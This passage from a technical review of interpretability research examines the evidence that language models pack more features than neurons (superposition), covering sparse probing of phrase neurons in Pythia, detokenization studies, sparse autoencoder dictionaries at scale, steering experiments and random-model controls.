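A neuron can respond to many features and still get a nearly perfect score, because the probe's dataset contains the phrase far more often than ordinary text does. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be active on 99% of occurrences of "social security" and on 1% of everything else. On the dataset, it would correctly identify 1,980 of the 2,000 positives and raise 80 false alarms among the 8,000 negatives, for an F1 of about 0.98. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, then in ten million tokens the neuron would be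 active on 99 occurrences of the phrase and about 100,000 other tokens.

Adding neurons together solves this problem. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that are active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of its words is present. Each also responds to other inputs, some of which activate it more strongly than the phrase does, so no threshold on a single neuron would isolate the phrase. But the three neurons have different lists of other inputs. If each has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on some phrase that the other two ignore, the sum is 3 for "social security" and 2 for its rivals. In the real model, the summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. They give similar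 plots for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B. (Layers count from 0, and in these models the neurons of layer 0 see only the current token, so layer 1 is the earliest place where a neuron could detect a phrase.)

### Why word sequences are easy to pack

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Only a tiny fraction are worth detecting, but these can still far outnumber the neurons. Exactly one sequence of a given length ends at each token, so two phrases of the same length can't cause simultaneous interference, the kind that is hard to remove.

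Suppose every phrase activates three neurons, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. When one phrase is present, the sum over its own neurons is 3, while the sum for any other phrase is at most 1. A layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 33.5 million pairs. Each phrase uses three pairs, and no two phrases share a pair, so the layer has room for about 11 million phrases, with each neuron responding to about 4,000. This scheme would break down if several phrases could be present at once, because three of them could each activate a different neuron of an absent fourth phrase, giving it a sum of 3 as well.

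A real layer could not use all this room, because a neuron cannot respond to an arbitrary list of phrases. A neuron in layer 1 receives roughly the sum of one contribution from the previous token and another from the current one. Suppose this sum exceeds the neuron's threshold for both "social security" and "prime factors". The sums for "social factors" and "prime security" have the same combined total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a neuron of this kind that is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also be active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. This matters little for common phrases, since hardly anyone writes "prime security". Separating a phrase from all *observed* combinations is therefore an easier standard to meet than separating it from all possible ones.

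Phrases also have the advantage of being either present or absent. A neuron can detect a two-token phrase by adding the evidence for each token and subtracting a threshold, as in ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are each 1 if their token is present and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for the full phrase and 0 for anything less. Judging whether a passage is in French is more gradual and relies on many weak clues, so a little interference could change the result. The findings for phrases may therefore not hold for other kinds of features, and Gurnee and colleagues don't expect them to transfer cleanly to continuous ones.

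### Superposition or composition

A feature that takes several neurons to detect could also be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model in which the best single neuron detects athletes' names poorly but the best five together detect them well. The five might be polysemantic neurons that jointly represent "athlete", or they might be a soccer neuron, a baseball neuron, and so on, in which case "athlete" is just the union of the sports. The same ambiguity arises with intersections. If a model had one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, a probe for "living female soccer player" would perform badly with one neuron and well with all three.

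The table shows the activation patterns that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Neurons active on a positive example | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Union, such as athletes in any sport | Usually one, and a different one for each sport | Little outside its own part of the category |
| Intersection, such as living female soccer players | All of them | Everything with its one property, such as other living people |
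| Superposition | Several together | Unrelated inputs, with different lists for different neurons |

Checking which neurons are active together is enough to identify a union, but it can't distinguish an intersection from superposition, because both involve neurons being active together. Distinguishing them requires looking at the rest of each neuron's activations, which again raises the difficulties of deciding whether a list of texts has a common theme. When Gurnee and colleagues looked more closely at their athlete neurons, they found that most responded to anything about a sport, not only its players' names, and that the hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

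The three "social security" neurons pass both checks reasonably well. They are active together, so this is not a union. The two sets of negative examples also rule out the obvious intersection, in which one neuron responds to "social" as the previous word and another to "security" as the current word, because each neuron is mostly inactive when only one of the words is present.

This check on single neurons is essential because a linear probe can detect a phrase that no neuron has computed. If one neuron is 1 when the previous word is "social", another is 1 when the current word is "security", and each is 0 otherwise, their sum is 2 for the phrase and at most 1 for anything else. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 then classifies every example correctly, even though only the probe computes the conjunction. Anyone using sparse probes to count phrases would have to screen each probe for this.

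Composition and superposition also compete for representational capacity, as Olah explains with neurons that are either on or off. Four such neurons have 16 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so the neurons can represent at most four features. If only one feature is ever present, each of the 16 patterns can represent a different feature, though a linear readout cannot pick out most of them. In language, phrases of a given length come closest to this second case. Features such as a person's sex and sport combine freely, so one would expect them to share neurons less.

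### Do the neuron axes matter?

Gurnee and colleagues tested the other rival explanation, rotation, in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. They multiplied the neuron activations by a random matrix to get the same number of new coordinates, each a random mixture of all the neurons. For each phrase, they trained one-coordinate probes on the most promising neurons and on the most promising mixtures, then compared the 50 best of each.

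The neurons did better than the random mixtures. For most phrases, between one and five neurons stood out, followed by a long tail of others that still did well. This is hard to explain if the feature directions are unrelated to the neuron axes. The test may understate the gap, because the task was easy and the random mixtures could benefit from clues in the surrounding text. However, a layer with one neuron for each phrase would beat the random mixtures by a wider margin, so the control does not favor superposition over dedicated neurons.

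A second measurement concerns how many neurons represent a phrase. F1 soon approaches its maximum as k grows, so Gurnee and colleagues plotted the logistic loss instead, which keeps falling as the probe becomes more confident in its correct answers. The loss fell along a power law up to some value of k and then leveled off abruptly. They suggest that this break might indicate the true number of neurons representing the phrase. However, the same break appears in their plots when the probe uses random mixtures, where there is no fixed set of neurons to run out of, so it may depend more on the dataset than on the phrase.

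This uncertainty affects the ratio s/r. Three neurons are enough to separate "social security", but a sparse probe leaves out redundant neurons, so its k is a lower limit on the number that take part. If that number is 3, a layer whose neurons each respond to 30 phrases represents ten times as many phrases as it has neurons. If it is 50, which is conceivable given the long tail of good neurons, the same layer represents fewer phrases than it has neurons.

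### Large weights and negative biases

The third piece of supporting evidence comes from the models' weights alone. A neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the incoming vector and adds a constant, the bias, before applying its nonlinearity. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by the neuron's bias. In all seven Pythia models they studied, the early layers had unusually large weights and strongly negative biases. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest.

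The prediction comes from an idealized case. Place n features, only one of which is ever present, at equal distances around a circle of radius α, and give each a neuron whose input weights point in that feature's direction. When a feature is present, its own neuron receives α², and the neurons of its two neighbors on the circle receive α² cos(2π/n). For a perfect readout, the bias b must reduce the first number to 1 and the second to 0:

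α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)), and then b = 1 − α².

| Features in two dimensions | Weight length α | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19.4 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −505.8 |

The closer together the features are, the more of each neuron's input is interference from neighboring features. The negative bias removes this interference, and the large weights preserve some of the signal.

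Gurnee and colleagues point out a gap in this derivation. It gives every feature its own neuron, so the features are in superposition in the two-dimensional input but not in the neurons. The researchers expect the same method of removing interference to work when there are fewer neurons than features. They call the pattern suggestive but acknowledge that something other than superposition could cause it.

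One such cause is that a neuron needs a high threshold to detect anything rare, however many meanings it has. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found that the neurons that recur across separately trained models, most of which have a clear interpretation, typically have larger weights and larger negative biases than others in the same layer. So within a layer, the pattern is associated with neurons that look monosemantic. This makes it poor evidence that early neurons are shared between features, though it is still decent evidence that they are selective.

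*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes early layers quite differently. It examines Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. The same model had 5,351 neurons that each detect a single token or a few variants of it, such as "weather" and "Weather". Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with simple patterns, which are few enough for many of them to have their own neuron.

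A layer would seem to have little need to share neurons while most of them are idle. Some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The detectors also cover single tokens, which are far fewer than phrases, although Voita and colleagues report similar trends for two- and three-token sequences. The largest Pythia model in the phrase study was also about a tenth the size of the largest OPT model. Both findings can be true, but crowding in Pythia's early layers should not count as a general fact about language models.

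### What 21 phrases can establish

Gurnee and colleagues considered their results the clearest evidence of superposition in full-scale language models at the time. But the results don't meet the team's own standard for conclusive evidence, which is to identify more features than neurons. They studied 21 phrases, and just over a hundred features in all, while even the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons in each layer.

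Gurnee and colleagues fill the gap with an argument based on what models can do. GPT-3 has about five million neurons, and they think it probably has information about more people than that. Most names take several tokens, so the model needs some nonlinear step to recognize them. This makes a shortage of neurons plausible, but they infer the number of features from the model's behavior. They also compare the number of people with the number of neurons in the whole model, while superposition is about a single layer.

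The phrase study is also purely observational. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence for them, and they put a successful probe near the bottom because stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behavior. Gurnee and colleagues removed context neurons to measure the effect, but they report no such test for the three "social security" neurons, so it is unclear whether later layers use their sum.

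### Later studies of how models join tokens

Researchers call the joining of tokens into words and phrases *detokenization*, and several groups have studied it since. The Google DeepMind team came closest to testing the shared neurons. They examined how Pythia-2.8B gets from an athlete's two-token name to the athlete's sport, a task that MLP layers 2 to 6 mostly carry out. Their simplest hypothesis, which resembled the explanation in the phrase study, was that many polysemantic neurons each detect the combination of first name and surname, and each adds all the stored facts about that person.

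Several of its predictions failed. Cutting the connections between these MLP layers clearly damaged the model's predictions, but it should have done little harm if the neurons worked independently. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for each fact, but the same neurons should have mattered for all of them if each neuron added all the facts.

The team also measured how much of the joining each neuron did. For a neuron's average activation E, they calculated

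E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

This quantity is 0 for a neuron that just adds up evidence from the two names, and 1 for one that activates only when both are present. They compared it before and after the neuron's own nonlinearity. In the median case, the nonlinearity accounted for only about 23% of it, so most of it came from earlier layers. The same measure would help screen out phrases whose conjunction exists only in a probe.

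These results are evidence against independent detectors in a single layer, but the model could still share neurons between features in a less orderly way. One neuron in layer 5 separated baseball players from other athletes well, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.17 to 0.28. It was also active on the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". If several layers build up a feature together, though, the number of neurons that a probe finds in one layer is a poor guide to how many the feature involves.

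Other studies give stronger evidence that models combine tokens, but they look at larger parts of the model. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word in Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a word-repetition prompt. With vectors from the best layers, the model reproduced the whole word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model evidently has internal representations for many words missing from its tokenizer's vocabulary, as the phrase study assumed, though perhaps not all.

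Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the mechanism in GPT-2's weights without running the model on any text. The model's first attention layer favors nearby tokens, and some of its attention heads favor tokens that belong together, such as "Liber" before "tarian" and "Peter" before "Jackson". This explains how information about the first token reaches the second, but it does not involve MLP neurons.

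The most detailed causal evidence comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that are normally one token, split them in two, and checked whether the model's late-layer vector at the second piece resembled its vector for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B this works for "po" + "or" and largely fails for "err" + "or". They then copied parts of the computation from successful splits into failed ones:

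- When the two words had the same second piece, copying the output of the attention layer in layer 1 moved the result 53% of the way toward the successful word.
- When they had the same first piece, as with "folder" and "food", copying the attention output achieved only 1%, and copying the MLP output achieved 53%.

Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models from eight families.

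The experiment replaced the output of the whole MLP layer at once, so it would have given the same result whether each word had a dedicated neuron or words shared neurons. Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP output up and down, and the match with the intact word changed smoothly. They take this as evidence against a lookup of discrete entries, but a looked-up entry would also grow and shrink smoothly, because they applied the scaling after the neurons' activations had been computed. Their method also works only for words that have a single-token form, so it can't be applied to "social security".

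The later work confirms, in far more models than the phrase study covered, that early layers join tokens, but it does not establish whether they use shared neurons to do so. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble a representation of a word's beginning before that of the full word, and concludes that their internal vocabulary is compositional. If the representation of a long word is partly built from those of its pieces, counting every word and phrase as a separate feature would overstate how many features a layer has to fit in.

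## Fitting a dictionary with more directions than dimensions

A sparse probe can only find features someone thought to test for, and testing one phrase at a time is a slow way to find as many features as a layer has neurons. Dictionary learning needs no list of features. It takes a large sample of unlabeled activation vectors and looks for a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the language model's activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model is thought to have. Many papers call both "features", which makes it easy to mistake the size of a dictionary for the number of features the model represents.

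### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder calculates how active each latent is. For an activation vector x with m coordinates, the activation of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the direction the encoder reads along, cᵢ is a constant that acts as a threshold, and b is a fixed vector. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the n latents:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

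Apart from b, this is the additive model again, with the learned directions dᵢ in place of the model's own feature directions. The researcher chooses n before training starts. Training then adjusts all the other numbers to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activations, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The directions dᵢ usually have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

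Without the sparsity penalty, a wide dictionary could reconstruct its inputs perfectly and still reveal nothing about their structure. It could copy any m-dimensional vector exactly with 2m latents, one for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. ReLU activations are never negative, so m latents would be enough for them.

The penalty also distorts the activations. Suppose a vector needs only one latent, whose correct value is a, and the SAE gives it the value f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates activations above λ/2 by that amount and sets smaller ones to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and they trained on the reconstruction error alone.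 McDougall and colleagues mostly use JumpReLU, a third variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold and values above it pass through unchanged.

An SAE's encoder is weaker than other methods of finding sparse combinations. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods but worried that these might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The SAE's encoder is one matrix followed by a ReLU, which is close to what an MLP layer can compute, so the model could plausibly access any feature the encoder recovers.

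### What a fit could fail to show

If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and only one feature is present at a time, the activation vectors lie on three rays. Three latents along those rays reconstruct every vector exactly, with one latent active for each vector. The dot product of any two of the directions is −1/2, so the ReLU removes all interference. Two latents could not do this, whatever their directions. If the activations instead formed a round cloud, three latents would still leave less error than two, but no orientation would be better than any other, and training from a different starting point would give different directions.

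If a layer uses superposition, a wide dictionary should do more than reconstruct its activations well. Its extra latents should stay in use and respond to recognizable things, and changing one should affect the model's output in a way that matches what it responds to. Dictionaries fitted to separately trained models should also share many latents. Any of these predictions could turn out false. Reconstruction alone is a poor test. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent at a time can reconstruct anything perfectly, since it has a direction for every possible vector.

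### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, one of the simplest language models that has an MLP layer. They fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 latents. During training, they periodically reset latents that had stopped activating so that they could learn to represent vectors the dictionary reconstructed badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents never activated on 100 million test examples, and 292 more activated on fewer than one in a million. The remaining 3,636 latents amount to about seven per neuron.

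One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among strong ones. No neuron responds to Arabic script in this way. The latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Across the top 20 examples of every neuron in the layer, Arabic script appears once.

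The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a dictionary to its activations. One latent in this dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent. Latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) also had counterparts, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Directions that reflect something training reliably produces should have such counterparts, and a round cloud of activations would not produce them.

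The team picked these four latents because simple rules can identify the text they respond to, so they may not be typical. To test the others, one author rated the interpretability of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered 412 samples spread evenly over the range of activations, which avoids the bias of top-20 lists. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for a latent's sample was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

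Ratings from one member of the team are weak evidence, so the automated tests matter. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude predicted new activations better from descriptions of latents than from descriptions of neurons. In the second, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely as the studied model's next token. Half of the candidates were tokens that the latent or neuron makes much more likely and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons.

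The output test is more informative about the latents than the activation test because the SAE never receives the model's outputs during training. If a latent's effect on the output matches the text that activates it, the SAE can't have been trained to produce that match.

But the test may be unfair to neurons. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of what activates their "John" neuron does not mention the name. Such a neuron would fail the output test even though its effect is consistent. Cammarata goes further, arguing that the field misread the early evidence about neurons and that researchers can study a network directly without first fitting a second model to untangle it. Both objections weaken the comparison with neurons more than they weaken the findings about latents.

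### Shuffled weights, ablation and pinning

Text has a lot of structure, so an SAE might find interpretable latents in any network that processes text. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which keeps the same numbers but destroys whatever the model learned. They then fitted a new dictionary to the shuffled model.

Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a period. Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of a broad category such as computer code, and the researchers could not find an interpretation for them. So text alone is enough to produce single-token latents, and training adds richer ones. However, the researchers compared the latents by reading through them instead of scoring them, and later experiments with random and untrained controls have made the difference look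 less clear.

The other checks changed a latent inside the trained model. In an *ablation*, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the layer and let the model continue. Without the Arabic latent, the model was worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting periods, which other scripts also use. In *pinning*, they held a latent at its highest observed value while the model wrote text. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue by counting. The text it wrote with a pinned latent fit their interpretation of that latent.

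They also replaced the whole layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured the share of the layer's benefit that survived:

share recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero. The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The latents therefore carry most of what the layer contributes, but some of the latents behind the 79% may not have a clear meaning. The researchers did not believe that their latents were completely monosemantic, and thought that the weak activations might contain some mixed meanings.

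These results are reasonable evidence that the 512 neurons carry many meaningful directions that nobody would find by inspecting neurons one at a time. The number of directions is harder to determine. For example, besides the main Arabic latent, the dictionary has several others that activate on Arabic and related scripts, including one that covers the prefix "al-", which the main latent misses. If the model has a single feature for Arabic script, counting latents would count it several times.

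### Comparison with other ways of choosing directions

While the Anthropic team worked on neurons, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fitted dictionaries mainly to the residual streams of two Pythia models, which are 512 and 1,024 numbers wide. They compared latents with four other sets of directions:

- the coordinates of the residual stream itself
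- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which picks perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the values are as far as possible from a bell curve

ICA is the strongest alternative to dictionary learning. It looks for directions along which the values are far from normally distributed. Interference from many small features should add up to a roughly normal distribution, so a direction with occasional large values stands out. But in their standard forms, neither PCA nor ICA can return more directions than the vector has dimensions.

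Cunningham and colleagues applied the automated interpretability score to 150 directions of each kind, using a dictionary twice as wide as the residual stream. In the early layers, the latents scored higher on average than all four alternatives, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 of the six-layer model, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the latents were barely better. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the 0.57 was for a description that combined the number 5 with personal names.

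An SAE latent has a built-in threshold and is inactive on most inputs, while a PCA direction is active on about half of them. This difference could have made latents easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of PCA or ICA directions active at once to the SAE's average, which removed only a small part of the gap.

In the same paper, dictionaries with *fewer* latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. Having more latents than dimensions therefore can't be what makes latents easier to interpret than coordinates. A better choice of axes would be enough to explain the difference, as in the example of two features rotated over two neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are also a weak baseline, because nothing makes them special. The better evidence for superposition is that scores did not fall as the dictionaries grew, so a larger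 dictionary contains more latents that are, on average, about as easy to describe as those in a small one.

Extra latents only help if they are in use. In the residual stream, the researchers could make a dictionary at least four times as wide as the vector before latents began to go unused. The fit often failed in MLP layers, except the early ones. A dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could end up with fewer than half of them active enough to score, leaving fewer scorable latents than neurons.

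This kind of failure should not happen under superposition, but it may reflect the training method more than the layer. ReLU leaves much of the activation space empty, so a latent can easily get stuck pointing where no activations occur, and many latents died even without a sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues kept most of their latents active by resetting dead ones, though their model had only one layer.

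To see whether the residual stream latents affect behavior, Cunningham and colleagues used sentences that mention Alice and Bob and then stop just before naming the person to whom Alice gives something. The model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with another name in Bob's place and recorded the latents. Then they ran the original sentence and changed a few latents to their values from the second version:

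x′ = x + Σ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen latents. If these latents carry the name, the model's predictions should move toward those for the other sentence. Changing a small number of latents achieved this with fewer and smaller edits than changing PCA components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

The dictionaries also missed a good deal of the information in the activations. Replacing layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 25 to 40. As Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural number of active latents. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break the activations down.

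### Dictionaries with millions of latents

The early models were small, and larger ones might work differently. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. At this scale, up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures. The team initialized each encoder direction to match its decoder direction and added a second loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In the end, only 7% of the latents were dead.

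Across GPT-4 and smaller models with the same design, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. This fits the idea that larger models represent more features. But they presumably also have wider residual streams, and a longer vector is harder to reconstruct from the same number of active latents.

How well the reconstruction preserves the model depends heavily on the measure. GPT-4's dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss, but the baseline for that score sets the residual stream to zero, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much training a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, and found that it would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By this measure, the part of the activations that 16 million latents fail to capture is still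 very important to the model.

Gao and colleagues measured causal effects in GPT-2 small by removing one latent at a time and recording how much the score of every possible output token changed over a stretch of text. The number of scores affected is roughly (L₁/L₂)², where L₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If s scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change, this formula gives s. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the scores, while removing a coordinate of the residual stream affected 60%, close to what one would expect from a random direction. For GPT-4, they acknowledge that a large share of the latents' random activations were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

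In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents to activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, because the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 65%.

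The team's best-known latent activates on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another activates on errors in code, such as division by zero or a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English.

For the bridge latent and three others chosen for their clarity, a second Claude model rated how well about a thousand activating texts matched each latent's description. Texts that activated a latent strongly matched its description closely, and texts that activated it weakly matched less well. The team also compared random samples of latents and neurons, and the latents were again easier to describe. For 82% of the latents it checked, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3, so most latents were not just copies of neurons.

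Templeton and colleagues also steered the model by changing the values of individual latents. When they held the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code error latent on a correct program made the model invent an error message. Setting that latent far below zero on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have given without the bug. When they raised a latent that responds to functions that add numbers, the model described a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as returning a sum and gave the answer 3.

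These experiments show that the directions can control the model's behavior in ways that match what activates the latents. But they cover only a handful of the roughly 12 million live latents, and they push activations well beyond their normal range. A direction that blends several related features might steer the model just as convincingly.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how wide these residual streams are, and outsiders can't inspect the models. Open releases have since let anyone run the same kind of test. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. At four selected layers of each model, the dictionaries have up to about a million latents. Google DeepMind (2025) says that, to its knowledge, this is the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

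*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. The widest have 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and the team reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the dictionaries. In one demonstration, a model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. One of the most active latents was for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

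| Model and vector | Dimensions | Latents | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, neurons | 512 | 4,096 | 3,636 |
| GPT-4, residual stream | Not public | 16 million | About 15 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream | Not public | 34 million | About 12 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, residual stream | 2,048 | 131,072 | Nearly all |

### Why more latents does not yet mean more features

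The researchers mostly chose the ratio of latents to dimensions in this table. The loss does not reward latents for being interpretable or for having matching effects on the output when changed, so those findings are real discoveries about directions in the model. But they concern individual latents, and superposition is a claim about how many separate features there are. Two simple examples show how a layer without superposition could pass the same tests.

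Suppose a model has ten features for colors and ten for shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction in a vector of 20 dimensions. On a green square, both features have a value of 1. An SAE can rebuild this vector with a "green" latent and a "square" latent, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single "green square" latent that points halfway between them, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ because the vector's length is √2. If the SAE has enough latents, the penalty therefore favors a separate one for each of the 100 combinations. That dictionary has five times as many latents as the vector has dimensions, even though the model has only one feature per dimension. Every latent still has a clear meaning, and adding its direction would push the model toward the right color and shape.

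In the other example, a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle in two dimensions. A dictionary with 52 evenly spaced latents, one for each week, can rebuild every point with a single active latent and leave only about 0.12% of the variance unexplained. Each latent would be easy to describe, and steering with it would change the season. All 52 activations are functions of the same two numbers, but they would still pass a simple test of independence because none is a weighted sum of the others.

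This is the same geometry as the 100 mutually exclusive features around a circle that Gurnee and colleagues used to explain large weights and negative biases. The weeks are in superposition if the model treats them as separate items, but not if it treats them as positions on one circle. A dictionary would fit both cases equally well, so distinguishing them requires looking at what later layers do with the vector.

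Some evidence suggests that real dictionaries do more than divide up a continuous space. If that were all they did, we would not expect a wider dictionary to keep the directions of a narrower one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that many latents in small dictionaries reappear in all larger ones, across sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. The study used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, so the result may not hold for every layer of a model that generates text. Interpretability scores are weaker evidence, because Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but still scored close to fully trained ones on several measures.

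The superposition hypothesis could hold even if the great majority of latents were duplicates, combinations or slices of something continuous. In the one-layer transformer, 513 separate features, or about one in seven of the latents in use, would be enough to exceed the number of neurons. In the widest Qwen dictionaries, 2,049 of the 131,072 latents, or 1.6%, would be enough. But these studies tested causal effects only on selected latents or small samples, and none showed that this many latents are separate features that the model uses.

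## Checking dictionaries against random and untrained controls

A dictionary's high score is evidence about a language model only if the score would have been lower if the model had learned nothing. Researchers test this with a *null model*, a copy of the experiment in which something random replaces the learned part. These tests have weakened several common arguments based on dictionaries, though some of the controls are not fully random.

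### What a control has to hold fixed

A latent depends on the text, the model's architecture, its trained weights, the dictionary learning method, and the scoring method. A useful control changes one of these and keeps the rest fixed.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What an equally good result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's weights | Text, architecture, dictionary training, scoring | The score does not depend on what the model learned |
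| Part of the dictionary, fixed at random values | Trained model, text, scoring | The score does not depend on learning that part |
| The dictionary's random starting point | Everything else | If the latents also match, the data favor particular directions |
| The dictionary, replaced by the raw activations | Trained model, task | The task does not need a dictionary |

When a random model gets the same score as a trained one, the fault lies with the measurement. The trained model may still use superposition, but the score isn't evidence for or against it.

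### Dictionaries fitted to untrained transformers

Bricken and colleagues had compared trained and shuffled weights in a model with one layer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted top-k dictionaries to the residual stream, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. For each model they compared five versions:

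- the trained model
- the model with Gaussian noise in every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token) and the output matrix left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

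In the last version, a token has no consistent vector, so latents should be impossible to describe. This version checks that the scoring procedure doesn't give every latent a high score.

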